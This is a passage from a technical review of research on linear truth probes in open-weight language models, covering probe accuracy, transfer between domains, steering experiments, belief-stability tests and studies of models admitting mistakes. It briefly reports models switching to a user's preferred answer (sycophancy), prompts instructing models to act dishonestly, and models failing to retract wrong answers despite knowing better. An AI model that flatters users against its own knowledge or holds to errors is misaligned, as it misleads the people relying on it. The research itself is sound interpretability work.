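In the example, s is 0.29 for true, 0.71 for neither and 0.79 for false. For each label, the method then finds the share of held-back statements whose correct label fitted at least as badly, counting the new statement as one of them. It keeps every label whose share exceeds 0.1.

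Suppose 24 of 99 held-back statements score at least 0.29, 4 score at least 0.71 and 3 score at least 0.79. The shares are 25%, 5% and 4%, so the prediction set contains only "true". If 14 statements had scored at least 0.71, the share for "neither" would be 15%, and the set would contain both "true" and "neither". The probe abstains when the set is empty or has more than one label.

The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, averaged over statements, if the new statements resemble the held-back ones. This guarantee may not hold for each type of statement separately, or for a new domain. The correct label here is the human one, so conformal prediction can show uncertainty about how a person would label a statement, but not uncertainty in the model itself. sAwMIL therefore only partly solves the problem of labels that differ from the model's knowledge.

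### Tests on 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the probes on 16 open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, released between February and September 2024. They scored classifications with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for classification no better than chance. The table shows their results averaged across models, using the best layer for each probe.

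| Method | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mass-Mean with conformal prediction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Three-class SVM on the last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement over Mass-Mean comes from training on the third class, invented statements. Mass-Mean was not trained on them, and its conformal version can return "neither" only for scores near the boundary, so it always classifies an invented statement as true if its score is far from the boundary on the "true" side. The SVM was trained on all three classes and, using only the last token, slightly outperformed sAwMIL when both had to classify every statement. The published scores in which sAwMIL does better apparently exclude the statements on which it abstained,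 as the paper says its headline transfer scores do.

The SVM's success also shows that the last token carries nearly all the information needed for these short sentences. When the SVM is applied to every token and the end of the claim isn't marked, its average falls to between 0.41 and 0.54, while sAwMIL's barely changes. Some of this drop is expected, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the SVM only on last tokens. But sAwMIL is the better choice for a claim in the middle of a conversation.

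They also argue that truth and falsehood are not opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" did not point in opposite ways. The two directions had an effective rank of 1.93 (1 would mean that they lie on one line, 2 that they are fully independent). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each direction separates one class from the other two, so invented statements affect both. In the two-coordinate example, true and false statements differ only along the horizontal axis, but comparing each class with the average of the other two gives (2, −3) for "true" and (−4, −3) for "false", which are almost perpendicular. The result does show that invented statements are distinct from true and false ones in the activations, but a probe could distinguish them by their strange names.

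### Transfer to other subjects

If a probe reads truth and not some feature specific to statements about cities, it should also work on statements about drugs and words. The next table gives sAwMIL's average scores for all statements, including those on which it would abstain.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicine | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
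| Medicine | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Probes trained on cities are the most accurate in their own domain but usually the least accurate in the other two. Probes trained on word definitions do best outside their own domain, perhaps because the definitions cover many more topics. Averaged over the two other domains, sAwMIL scores 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81 when trained on cities, medicine and words. The last-token SVM scores 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77, and Mass-Mean only 0.22, 0.21 and 0.43.

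These scores are somewhat inflated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the score from the best layer for each test domain, but someone using the probe on unlabelled statements could not tell which layer is best. The same kind of generator also produced the invented names in all three domains, which may make it easier for the probe to recognise "neither" statements in a new domain than to tell true statements from false ones.

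*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer over a wider range, with five types of statement written or adapted for the study: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Its probes used logistic regression, another linear classifier, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored above 0.95 within each dataset, and a probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four.

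The result for fiction matters for belief stability. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true because it is true in the story, whereas P-StaT would label it neither true nor false. If a probe trained on facts about the world also ranks true claims about Frodo above false ones, it may be detecting something like agreement with the training text, which facts about geography and claims about Tolkien's story can both have.

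The probes largely failed to transfer to two other datasets, where they scored about 0.55. In one, a model answered a science or mathematics question, then received it again from a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. But a model might switch because it treats the expert's opinion as evidence and changes its belief, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer as false.

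The other dataset used prompts that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and it labeled true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. On these reversed labels, a probe would score near 0 if it read literal truth regardless of the instructions and near 1 if it read obedience to them, but the actual score was not close to either.

Training one probe on all the datasets together restored high scores on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of varying generality coexist, some shared by every domain and others by only a few or one. To separate them, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations, then trained single-domain probes on what remained. The directions these last probes found were accurate in their own domain but near chance in others. So a shared direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer.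 However, that direction can't represent literal truth if it also works on the dataset that reverses the labels.

Comparing directions by eye, or by the ordinary cosine of the angle between them, can mislead. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Suppose two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The ordinary cosine between the directions is −0.8, which is close to opposite, but the cosine weighted by these variances is 0.83, and the probes usually agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

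Chat tuning also changes how well probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the five types scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat-tuned version. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the reverse for transfer between cities, medicine and words, which averaged 0.77 in chat-tuned models and 0.68 in base models. Tuning may make models represent truth more similarly across factual subjects but more differently in sycophantic answers, although the two studies used different probes and mostly different models.

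### Is a probe reading a belief?

A probe is trained to find a pattern, and a large activation contains many patterns, so the probe may decode information that plays no part in what the model does next. The pattern may also correlate with truth only for some kinds of sentences, and fail when the sentences change, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they added negations. Later work suggests partial remedies. TTPD, a probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues published in 2024, fits one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead include negated sentences in training, but only those with a simple "not".

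Interventions address the worry that the information is unused. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stop the model at "The city of Riga is in", push the activation of the last token along a probe's truth direction, and measure the change in the log-probability of "Latvia". They repeat this in the opposite direction and with random tokens in place of "Latvia". The effect they want is

β₃ = (Δ⁺correct − Δ⁻correct) − (Δ⁺random − Δ⁻random)

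Suppose the forward push raises "Latvia" by 0.3 and the random token by 0.1, while the backward push lowers "Latvia" by 0.2 and leaves the random token unchanged. Then β₃ is (0.3 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.4. Subtracting the random token's change removes any effect that is the same for all words.

They ran this for 48 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for the larger of the two pushes, which was three standard deviations of the probe's scores.

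| Probe | Combinations with a significant effect | Average size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-Mean | 24 | 0.16 |
| SVM | 34 | 0.33 |
| TTPD | 40 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL | 41 | 0.44 |

The directions found by TTPD and sAwMIL therefore usually influence the output somewhat. The two directions differ too little in their influence to matter, even though TTPD classifies statements much less accurately, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction.

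But the test uses the absolute size of the effect, so a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would count as a success. The comparison with random tokens is also easy to pass, because a push that favoured country names in general would make "Latvia" more likely too. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be a stricter test.

Ying and colleagues made a comparison of this stricter kind using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one domain raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average. Pushing them along the shared direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer had been four times as probable as the wrong one, the first change would make it about 4.2 times as probable, and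 the second about 3.7 times.

The effects were tiny, especially where the model first preferred the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be a blend of narrower ones, which helps detect falsehoods but which the model itself doesn't rely on. If so, the most general probe would be the least likely to measure a belief, even though it would be the best at sorting true statements from false ones.

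Both intervention experiments also measure only the model's answer to the question asked. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, an intervention that pushes the model away from treating "Surat is in India" as true should also change its related advice, such as which currency a visitor to Surat should bring.

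## What does retraining a probe show about stability?

The probe version of P-StaT changes the labels used to train a probe and leaves the language model unchanged. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest form. The researchers train one sAwMIL probe with the baseline labels and a second on the same activations after relabelling one group of Neither statements as true. They then count the held-out true statements that only the first probe classifies as true.

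### How far a boundary turns and moves

A linear probe is a direction θ and a constant β, so retraining can change two things. The direction can turn, which the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions measures:

cos(θ, θ′) = θ · θ′ / (|θ| |θ′|)

A cosine of 1 means the direction did not turn, and 0 means it turned by a right angle. The boundary can also shift without turning, and the difference β′ − β measures this shift.

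The made-up activations used earlier to explain Mass-Mean show both changes. With the invented cities labelled "not true", θ was (2, −3) and β was 2.5. If the experimenter relabels the two invented cities as true, the average of the true class becomes (5, 5) and the average of the other class becomes (1, 2), so θ′ is (4, 3) and β′ is −22.5. The table shows the scores and adds a held-out statement about Riga.

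| Statement | Activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | (4, 3) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mâcon is in France | (6, 1) | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Riga is in Latvia (held out) | (4, 1) | 7.5 | −3.5 |

The cosine between the two probe directions is −0.06, an angle of about 93 degrees, yet only the Riga statement is retracted. A large change in direction therefore need not cause many retractions. Ying and colleagues use a covariance-weighted cosine because two directions can differ greatly in angle and still sort real activations in much the same way.

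β falls by 25, but the size of that drop depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Dividing β by the length of θ allows a fair comparison, and gives 0.7 before retraining and −4.5 after.

### From 47% to about 5%

In the 16-model versions of the paper from December 2025 and January 2026, relabelling synthetic word definitions as true and retraining the probes led to the retraction of 3,233 of 6,915 baseline beliefs (46.8%), and more than half in some models. The probes' directions often rotated by nearly 90 degrees. In the 21-model version, the retraction rate is about 5%.

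The table gives retractions as a share of baseline beliefs, calculated from the published counts and pooled across models.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models: Synthetic | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| 16 models: Fictional | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 16 models: Fictional (T) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 16 models: Noise | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 21 models: Synthetic | 0.8–0.9% | about 3% | about 5% |

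Outside the word domain, the early results were less dramatic than "instability" suggests. For cities, synthetic relabelling caused 213 retractions but 274 expansions, so the retrained probes recognised slightly more true statements than the original ones. For medicine, there were 460 retractions and 786 expansions. The probes got much worse at recognising true statements only for words, where the share they accepted fell from 70% to 45%.

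Between the versions, Dies and colleagues added five models, which raised the largest size from about 15 to 72 billion parameters. They also added the second synthetic set, so when Synthetic (TF) counts as true, the probe now has to separate it from Synthetic (Fi). The held-out set for words shrank from 618 true statements per model to 600.

The new models alone can't account for the fall. If the original 16 had kept their counts, and the probes for the five new models had accepted all 600 held-out statements and retracted none, the pooled rate would still be 33% (3,233 out of 9,915). So the results for at least some of the original models must have changed a great deal, even though their weights stayed the same.

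This is a serious problem for the interpretation in the first version, where Dies and colleagues argued that because the activations stay fixed, the disruptions reflect "genuine weaknesses in the underlying veracity geometry" and not artefacts of training or optimisation. Fixed activations do rule out changes in the model itself. But the choice of statements, the labels and the fitting of the probe can still vary, and one or more of these can evidently change the result by a factor of nine.

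### The latest rates

The 21-model data also weaken the link between familiarity and probe results. For cities, relabelling fictional statements causes retractions in 2.2% of baseline beliefs, compared with 0.8–0.9% for either synthetic set. The prompting result was the reverse, with synthetic lists leading the median model to withdraw about twice as many beliefs about cities as fictional lists did. Group size would also lead us to expect more retractions from the synthetic sets, because relabelling them changes far more labels.

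The difference is small in absolute terms. In the 16-model version, the baseline probes accepted about 585 of the 625 held-out city statements per model. If that count still holds, 2.2% is about 13 statements and 0.8–0.9% is about 5. But familiar fiction should have had its clearest advantage on cities, because the gap in familiarity between fictional and synthetic statements is widest there.

For medicine, random vectors labelled as true cause about as many retractions as synthetic statements do, around 3% in each case. The comparison is reasonably fair because the groups are similar in size (871 vectors and 1,000 statements in each synthetic set). It gives no sign that the meaning of the invented drug claims matters, since adding meaningless points to the probe's training data shifts the boundary about as much.

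Dies and colleagues now write that synthetic perturbations "generally" cause more instability than fictional ones, particularly in the behavioural tests. Most of the support for that claim has to come from the prompting results.

The two kinds of test also give different results when chat-tuned models are compared with base models. In the 16-model version, probes tended to produce more expansions on chat-tuned models and more retractions on base models. Prompts tended to produce the reverse. Neither pattern held for every model, but if both tests measured a single underlying stability, they should not have shown opposite tendencies.

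### A different probe gives a different ranking

Dies and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with Mass-Mean, the probe that compares averages. In the 21-model version, random noise caused the retraction of 40% of baseline beliefs about cities, 54% about medicine and 79% about words. The next table compares Mass-Mean's retraction rates for medicine and words in the two versions, again calculated from the counts.

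| Group relabelled as true | Medicine, 16 models | Medicine, 21 models | Words, 16 models | Words, 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (TF) | 3.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Fictional | 52.0% | 4.7% | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| Fictional (T) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Noise | 8.4% | 53.5% | 5.6% | 78.9% |

Fictional statements disturbed Mass-Mean most in the earlier version, but noise does in the later one. In medicine, the values for fictional statements and noise almost swapped. So this Mass-Mean result failed to carry over to the later version, as did sAwMIL's result for words.

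Dies and colleagues attribute these large shifts to the probe's sensitivity rather than to instability in the models. They argue that Mass-Mean depends on the average of each class, so its boundary can move a long way when a group of activations far from the rest changes class.

The distances in the 16-model version support this account. Dies and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the activations for different types of statement are. This is roughly the average distance the points in one group must move to match the other group.

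| Distance from true statements | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Noise | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

On average, synthetic statements lie close to the true and false ones, while fictional statements lie far from both. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the fictional statements lie near the others too. sAwMIL is built on a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on the points closest to it and is largely unaffected by distant points already on the right side, whereas an average is affected most by distant points.

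In a small example, two true statements have activations (4, 0) and (6, 0), two false ones have (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two fictional ones are both at (3, 40). With the fictional statements labelled "not true" at baseline, Mass-Mean has θ = (3, −20) and β = 189.5 and accepts all four real-world statements, including the false ones. Relabelling the fictional statements "true" gives θ′ = (3, 20) and β′ = −207.5. Mass-Mean then rejects all four real-world statements, so both true ones are retractions. Under both labellings, a support vector machine trained on the same points accepts only the two true statements of those four, and its direction turns by about 3 degrees.

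The example fits the early results, in which fictional statements disturbed Mass-Mean most and sAwMIL least or nearly least. It may also explain why Fictional (T) disturbed Mass-Mean so much less. Splitting the fictional group between the two classes pulls both averages in the same direction, so much of the effect on their difference cancels out. If this explanation is right, the gap between 52.0% and 0.6% in medicine has little to do with which claims are true in their stories.

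### Why trust sAwMIL?

If Mass-Mean's retractions reflect the probe, sAwMIL's might too. Several kinds of evidence support sAwMIL. In the paper that introduced it, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that it recognised Neither statements better than Mass-Mean, transferred better to other domains and had more influence on the model's output.

Dies and colleagues also report that sAwMIL behaved more consistently across models than Mass-Mean. In the 16-model version, how far sAwMIL's direction turned depended mainly on which group they relabelled. Mass-Mean's direction turned by nearly a right angle in certain models regardless of the group, which suggests that the turn was due to how those models' activations are spread out.

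Each probe uses the layer where earlier work found the best separation between true and other statements for that model and domain, such as layer 18 of 32 for city statements in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The 21-model version repeats the analysis on the two layers on either side, here layers 16 to 20. This guards against a result peculiar to one layer, but it is a mild test because each layer revises the vector from the one before, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. It also does not address the doubt about Mass-Mean, which concerns how a probe draws a boundary and would arise at any layer.

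A later study by two members of the group and the philosopher Branden Fitelson provides further support. It used probes to estimate how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. In it, Dies and colleagues found that an ordinary support vector machine broadly reproduced the results from sAwMIL, while Mass-Mean reproduced them only weakly. They consider the weak match unsurprising because their measure needs calibrated probabilities for three classes, which Mass-Mean was not designed to supply. But sAwMIL is itself a support vector machine with extra steps to choose the tokens, so the agreement between the two is less independent than it looks.

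In the same study, the ranking of beliefs from more to less stable was fairly reproducible, but the absolute values depended on the probe and on the method of estimating conditional probabilities. Dies and colleagues describe probe outputs as estimates of a model's support for a claim, not direct observations of its beliefs. Their study didn't measure retractions, but this caution applies at least as strongly to a retraction rate that fell from 47% to 5% when the probe was retrained under the same name.

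Together, these arguments make a good case that sAwMIL detects truth under ordinary labels. They support its retraction rates much less, because a retraction depends just as much on the second probe. That probe is trained on labels that count both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its denial as true, and there is no reason to expect a model to have a direction for such a category. The steering experiments used directions trained on ordinary labels, so they don't show that the relabelled direction affects the model's behavior. Repeating them with the relabelled direction would test whether it does.

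There is also some risk of choosing a probe for its conclusions. In the 16-model version, noise led to the retraction of only 1–8% of beliefs under Mass-Mean, depending on the domain. Much of the case against Mass-Mean was that fictional statements disturbed it most, whereas sAwMIL gave the opposite ranking. Mass-Mean may well be wrong here, for the geometric reasons above, but sAwMIL's ranking also depends partly on how support vector machines work. Noise gives a better reason to reject Mass-Mean, because meaningless vectors should not change verdicts about Surat under any theory of familiarity. sAwMIL does far better on that test, though in medicine its response to noise is as large as the effect it is supposed to detect.

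At rates this low, ordinary variation between training runs could also matter. Dies and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the strength of regularisation, which limits how closely the probe fits its training data. Retraining a probe with the baseline labels on a fresh sample of statements would change some verdicts too. If it changed 1% of them, the synthetic result for cities would be indistinguishable from no effect.

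### Why fixed activations cannot show a change of belief

Write h(s) for the activation the model computes for statement s. The two verdicts on Surat depend on

θ · h(Surat) + β and θ′ · h(Surat) + β′

The model contributes only h(Surat). Its weights and input don't change, so neither does any belief it has about Surat, wherever in the network it might be stored. Only the probe's direction and constant differ. Similarly, lowering the cut-off for high blood pressure gives some people a new diagnosis without changing anyone's blood pressure.

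This holds for any probe, however accurate. Even a probe that measured belief perfectly would measure something else after being retrained on a different definition of truth. Dies and colleagues recognised this limit in the first version of their paper, writing that they studied how truth directions emerge from fixed activations "rather than how LLMs revise beliefs". In the 21-model version they aptly compare relabelling to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples from which a classifier learns, though here the classifier is the probe.

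The test does measure how well the boundary around true statements holds up when its definition expands to include synthetic statements. That depends partly on the model, which determines where each statement lies. If true and synthetic statements lie together on one side of the false ones, a single boundary can include both without leaving any out. If the synthetic statements lie where no boundary can do this, the retrained probe has to exclude some true statements to include them. Few retractions mean that the boundary for the new definition still includes nearly all the true statements the probe accepted before.

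A low retraction rate is only modest evidence about the model, because linear probes are so flexible. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, and the cities training set in the 16-model version contained 4,746 items. A probe's boundary can therefore change direction in many ways to accommodate a new group without changing its earlier classifications. Retraining the probe with an arbitrary group of false statements relabelled as true would show how much of the apparent stability comes from this flexibility. If the probe still accepted nearly all the statements it had previously classified as true, a low retraction rate would reveal little about how the model organises truth.

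A low retraction rate also does not guarantee that the model will keep its answers. The retrained probes retract fewer than one in a hundred beliefs about cities after synthetic relabelling, while a list of synthetic statements in the prompt leads the median model to withdraw about half. These results do not conflict, but they also do not show that the model still encoded Surat's location as true while it answered otherwise, because the probes read activations from sentences without the list.

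## Does a model's internal state change when its answer does?

Retraining a probe changes the instrument and leaves the model's activations as they were. To find out whether a reframing changes what a model encodes, a researcher has to do the reverse: train a probe once, keep it fixed, and change what the model reads. For the Surat sentence, that means comparing

θ · h(Surat) + β with θ · h(Surat, after the list) + β

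The direction θ and the constant β are the same in both, so any difference comes from the activation h. P-StaT does not include this comparison, but other researchers have made similar comparisons using premises, rewording, long conversations, pressure from users and implanted facts.

### Four possible outcomes

The answer can change or stay the same, and so can the reading. Each combination has at least two explanations.

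| | Reading stays "true" | Reading becomes "not true" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays "true" | The belief is stable, or the reframing was too weak to test it | The encoding weakened but not enough to change the answer, or the probe failed |
| Answer becomes "not true" | The model says something other than what it encodes, or the probe misses the change | The encoding moved, or the probe reads only the answer the model is about to give |

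If the answer changes but the probe's reading doesn't, the model may still encode the statement about Surat's location as true and answer differently for another reason, such as interpreting the question as being about the list. But a probe on layer 14 can't detect a change that happens in layer 25. It may also detect information about Surat's location that the model doesn't use when it answers.

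If both change, the list may have altered the encoding itself, or the probe may have learned to detect the model's endorsement of a claim instead of its truth. The second explanation is hard to exclude because, in most data for training probes, the true claim is also the one the model would endorse.

A change in the reading can reveal influence even when the answer stays the same. As *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out, an answer changes only when the pressure on it is stronger than the model's initial preference for it. Suppose two models favour "true" by 1 and 3 units of log-odds, and the same list reduces each preference by 2 units. Only the first model changes its answer, so a retraction rate would rank the two far apart even though the list influenced them equally.

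### Does the probe still work in context?

Researchers usually train probes on bare sentences such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A probe may fail on a sentence that follows a hundred others because it wasn't trained on that kind of input, even if the model's encoding of the fact is intact. These made-up scores show three ways a probe's reading could change after a list.

| | Surat is in India | Surat is in Nepal | Gap |
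|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| All scores shift | −1 | −9 | 8 |
| The gap collapses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The gap reverses | −3 | 2 | −5 |

With a cut-off of 0, the probe's label for the true sentence changes both when all scores shift and when the gap between the two sentences' scores reverses. But a uniform shift leaves the gap unchanged, so it is not evidence of a change in belief. Comparing gaps instead of single scores avoids mistaking one for the other. If the gap collapses, the model may have stopped separating the two claims, or it may now separate them along a direction the probe does not measure. Testing the probe on unrelated facts helps to distinguish these cases, because a probe that still classifies statements about drugs correctly after the same list has not failed altogether.

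*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) checked whether a change of format shifts a truth probe's scores uniformly. The study trained its probe on bare sentences in raw text but needed to apply it to text in chat format. On held-out statements in chat format, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on that format, which scored about 0.98. Only the offset differed, so the study reports gaps between scores rather than their absolute values. This is reassuring about chat formatting, but a chat template changes the input much less than a hundred claims about invented cities do.

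Irrelevant text can move a reading a long way. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo 7B, all now several generations old. One of their datasets consists of school science questions with supporting premises. For example, "December is during the winter for New York" supports the answer that New York has its shortest days in December. They measured the premise effect, which is the change in the probe's probability for an answer when the premise comes before it:

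PE = p(answer, after the premise) − p(answer alone)

They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence and divided the size of the resulting change by the premise effect. A ratio of 0 means the irrelevant text had no effect, and 1 means it changed the reading as much as the real premise did.

In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises assigned answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premise was given. Relevant premises raised this to 0.78 for answers they supported and lowered it to 0.24 for answers they contradicted, so the probability moved in the right direction. But irrelevant text had a similarly large effect. The ratio of its effect to that of relevant premises was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. A probe trained on answers with premises did better, with ratios of 0.52 and 0.58. Part of this improvement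 came from a larger denominator, as the effect of premises on supported answers grew from 0.28 to 0.42.

Given these ratios, a changed reading after the invented-city list would be weak evidence by itself. The list would also have to change the same probe's reading on the Surat sentence more than an equally long list with no relevant content does.

Some of the movement reflects inference by the model. Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise towards "false", then used the same direction to read the answer that followed. The probability of answers the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of answers it contradicted rose. The direction therefore helps to carry the truth of one sentence over to the next, which a broken probe could not explain. In OLMo, the later layers of the chat-tuned version were more sensitive than those of the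 base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Chat tuning may make a model more likely to encode earlier statements as true because the text asserts them.

Training a new probe on reworded statements can show whether an encoding was lost or only moved. If the new probe succeeds where a fixed probe fails, the information is still there in a different place. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this method on ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained and tested a new probe on each altered version.

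They compared the probes' performance with how unusual the text was for the model, which they measured by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements, all methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance then fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a non-linear one and −0.64 for the model's own true-or-false answers. The answers and the encoding got worse together, and the answers got worse faster.

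On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the non-linear probe's performance fell at least as steeply for questions the model answered correctly in their original form (−0.67) as for the full set (−0.53). A correct answer to the original wording therefore does not guarantee a robust encoding. Negation was an exception, as it barely affected the new non-linear probes. This suggests that the fixed probes, not the models, caused the failures Herrmann and Levinstein found on negated sentences.

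Haller and colleagues' results are good evidence that rewording can damage the encoding, but they have two limits. Heavy typos and machine translation can destroy some of a statement's meaning, in which case a model should become less sure. AUROC also describes a whole set of statements, so it can't show whether the encoding changed for the individual statements where the model changed its answer.

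### When models admit mistakes

A model can also admit that an answer it has just given is wrong. Yang and Jia (2025) call this "retraction" in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, though the term means nearly the reverse in P-StaT. They compare the knowledge a model shows when asked directly, a probe's reading just after the model has answered, and what the model says next.

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that often produce wrong answers. The Wikidata questions ask for someone who meets two conditions, such as a politician who was born in New York City. The Celebrity questions name a parent and ask for a child. If a model answered the New York question with Hillary Clinton, Yang and Jia asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept the error only if those replies contradicted the original answer, so the model had the knowledge to reject every wrong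 answer in the test.

They then put the answer back into the model's turn and let the model continue. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the continuation retracted the answer, and agreed with human annotators in 77 of 80 cases. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each model retracted, without intervention and with the steering described below.

| Model | Questions | No steering | Steered towards "incorrect" | Steered towards "correct" |
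|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikidata | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrity | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wikidata | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Celebrity | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Wikidata | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Celebrity | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0% |

Without steering, the models did not retract most of the wrong answers that contradicted their stored knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B did better, retracting 53% of its wrong Wikidata answers. Yang and Jia did not study reasoning models, which often correct themselves during their reasoning.

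Yang and Jia trained linear probes to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, using 2,400 questions from three other datasets, half of them answered correctly. They applied the probes to the model's activations at the end of each answer and called the result the model's "momentary belief". This measure predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, but it predicted much better whether the model would later retract it. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, the probe usually classified that answer as correct.

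So the reading of these models' internal state mostly agreed with the wrong answer as they wrote it, rather than showing a detected error that the output didn't mention. Both the reading and the answer conflicted with the knowledge the models showed when asked directly. This is not quite a change of belief, because the questions differ. A model can store the fact that Clinton was born in Chicago without having combined it with the condition about New York by the time it finishes writing her name.

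Ordinary uncertainty does not explain the pattern. Three uncertainty measures, based on token probabilities and on how much repeated answers varied, predicted admissions barely better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53.

Yang and Jia then used steering to test whether the momentary belief affects what the model writes. From the same 2,400 questions, they computed a Mass-Mean direction (the difference between the two class averages). They then changed the activation at the last token of the answer by adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction. Subtracting it made the models retract at least 70% of their wrong answers, and adding it nearly stopped retractions.

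The effect is strong, but steering towards "incorrect" made Llama 3.1 8B reject almost any answer without making it better at finding mistakes. On Wikidata, its precision and recall imply that it rejected about 87% of its correct answers after steering, compared with 3% before.

Steering also changed whether the model kept writing after its answer. Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after 74% of its Wikidata answers without steering, 99% when steered towards "correct" and less than 1% when steered towards "incorrect". Because a model that stops can't retract its answer, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to force the model to continue, and steering still had a large effect.

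In the paper's control, adding "is" after the answer more than doubled the share of wrong Wikidata answers that the unsteered model retracted, from 26% to 57%. The probe reading is taken at the end of the answer, before "is", so the added word cannot change it. The paper does not point out that the model's behaviour therefore changed a great deal while this reading stayed the same. On the Celebrity questions, "is" made almost no difference (14.8% and 14.3%), so its effect depends on the kind of question.

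The wording of the question also affected how often the model retracted its mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began with "Can you name" and 6% when it ended with "Just name one". A model's momentary belief therefore influences whether it retracts a mistake, but its retraction rate is a poor measure of how many mistakes it detects internally.

A test on school mathematics shows why steering experiments need a control. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong and steered the model near the first mistake in its working. It then reached the right final answer in 38% of cases when steered towards "incorrect" and 18% when steered towards "correct", so nearly half of the improvement may come from disturbing the model at that point, regardless of direction.

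**Fine-tuning.** Finally, Yang and Jia trained the models to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama 3.1 8B then called 85% of its wrong Wikidata answers and 90% of its wrong Celebrity answers incorrect. The original probe, applied unchanged, tracked correctness better than before. Yang and Jia conclude that training gave the model more accurate beliefs. Training may also have taught the model to represent, by the end of the answer, which phrase it will add next, and the probe is applied at that point. The trained model was also less cautious about calling answers incorrect. Its precision on Wikidata implies that it did so for about 24% of its correct answers.

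### Encodings that move

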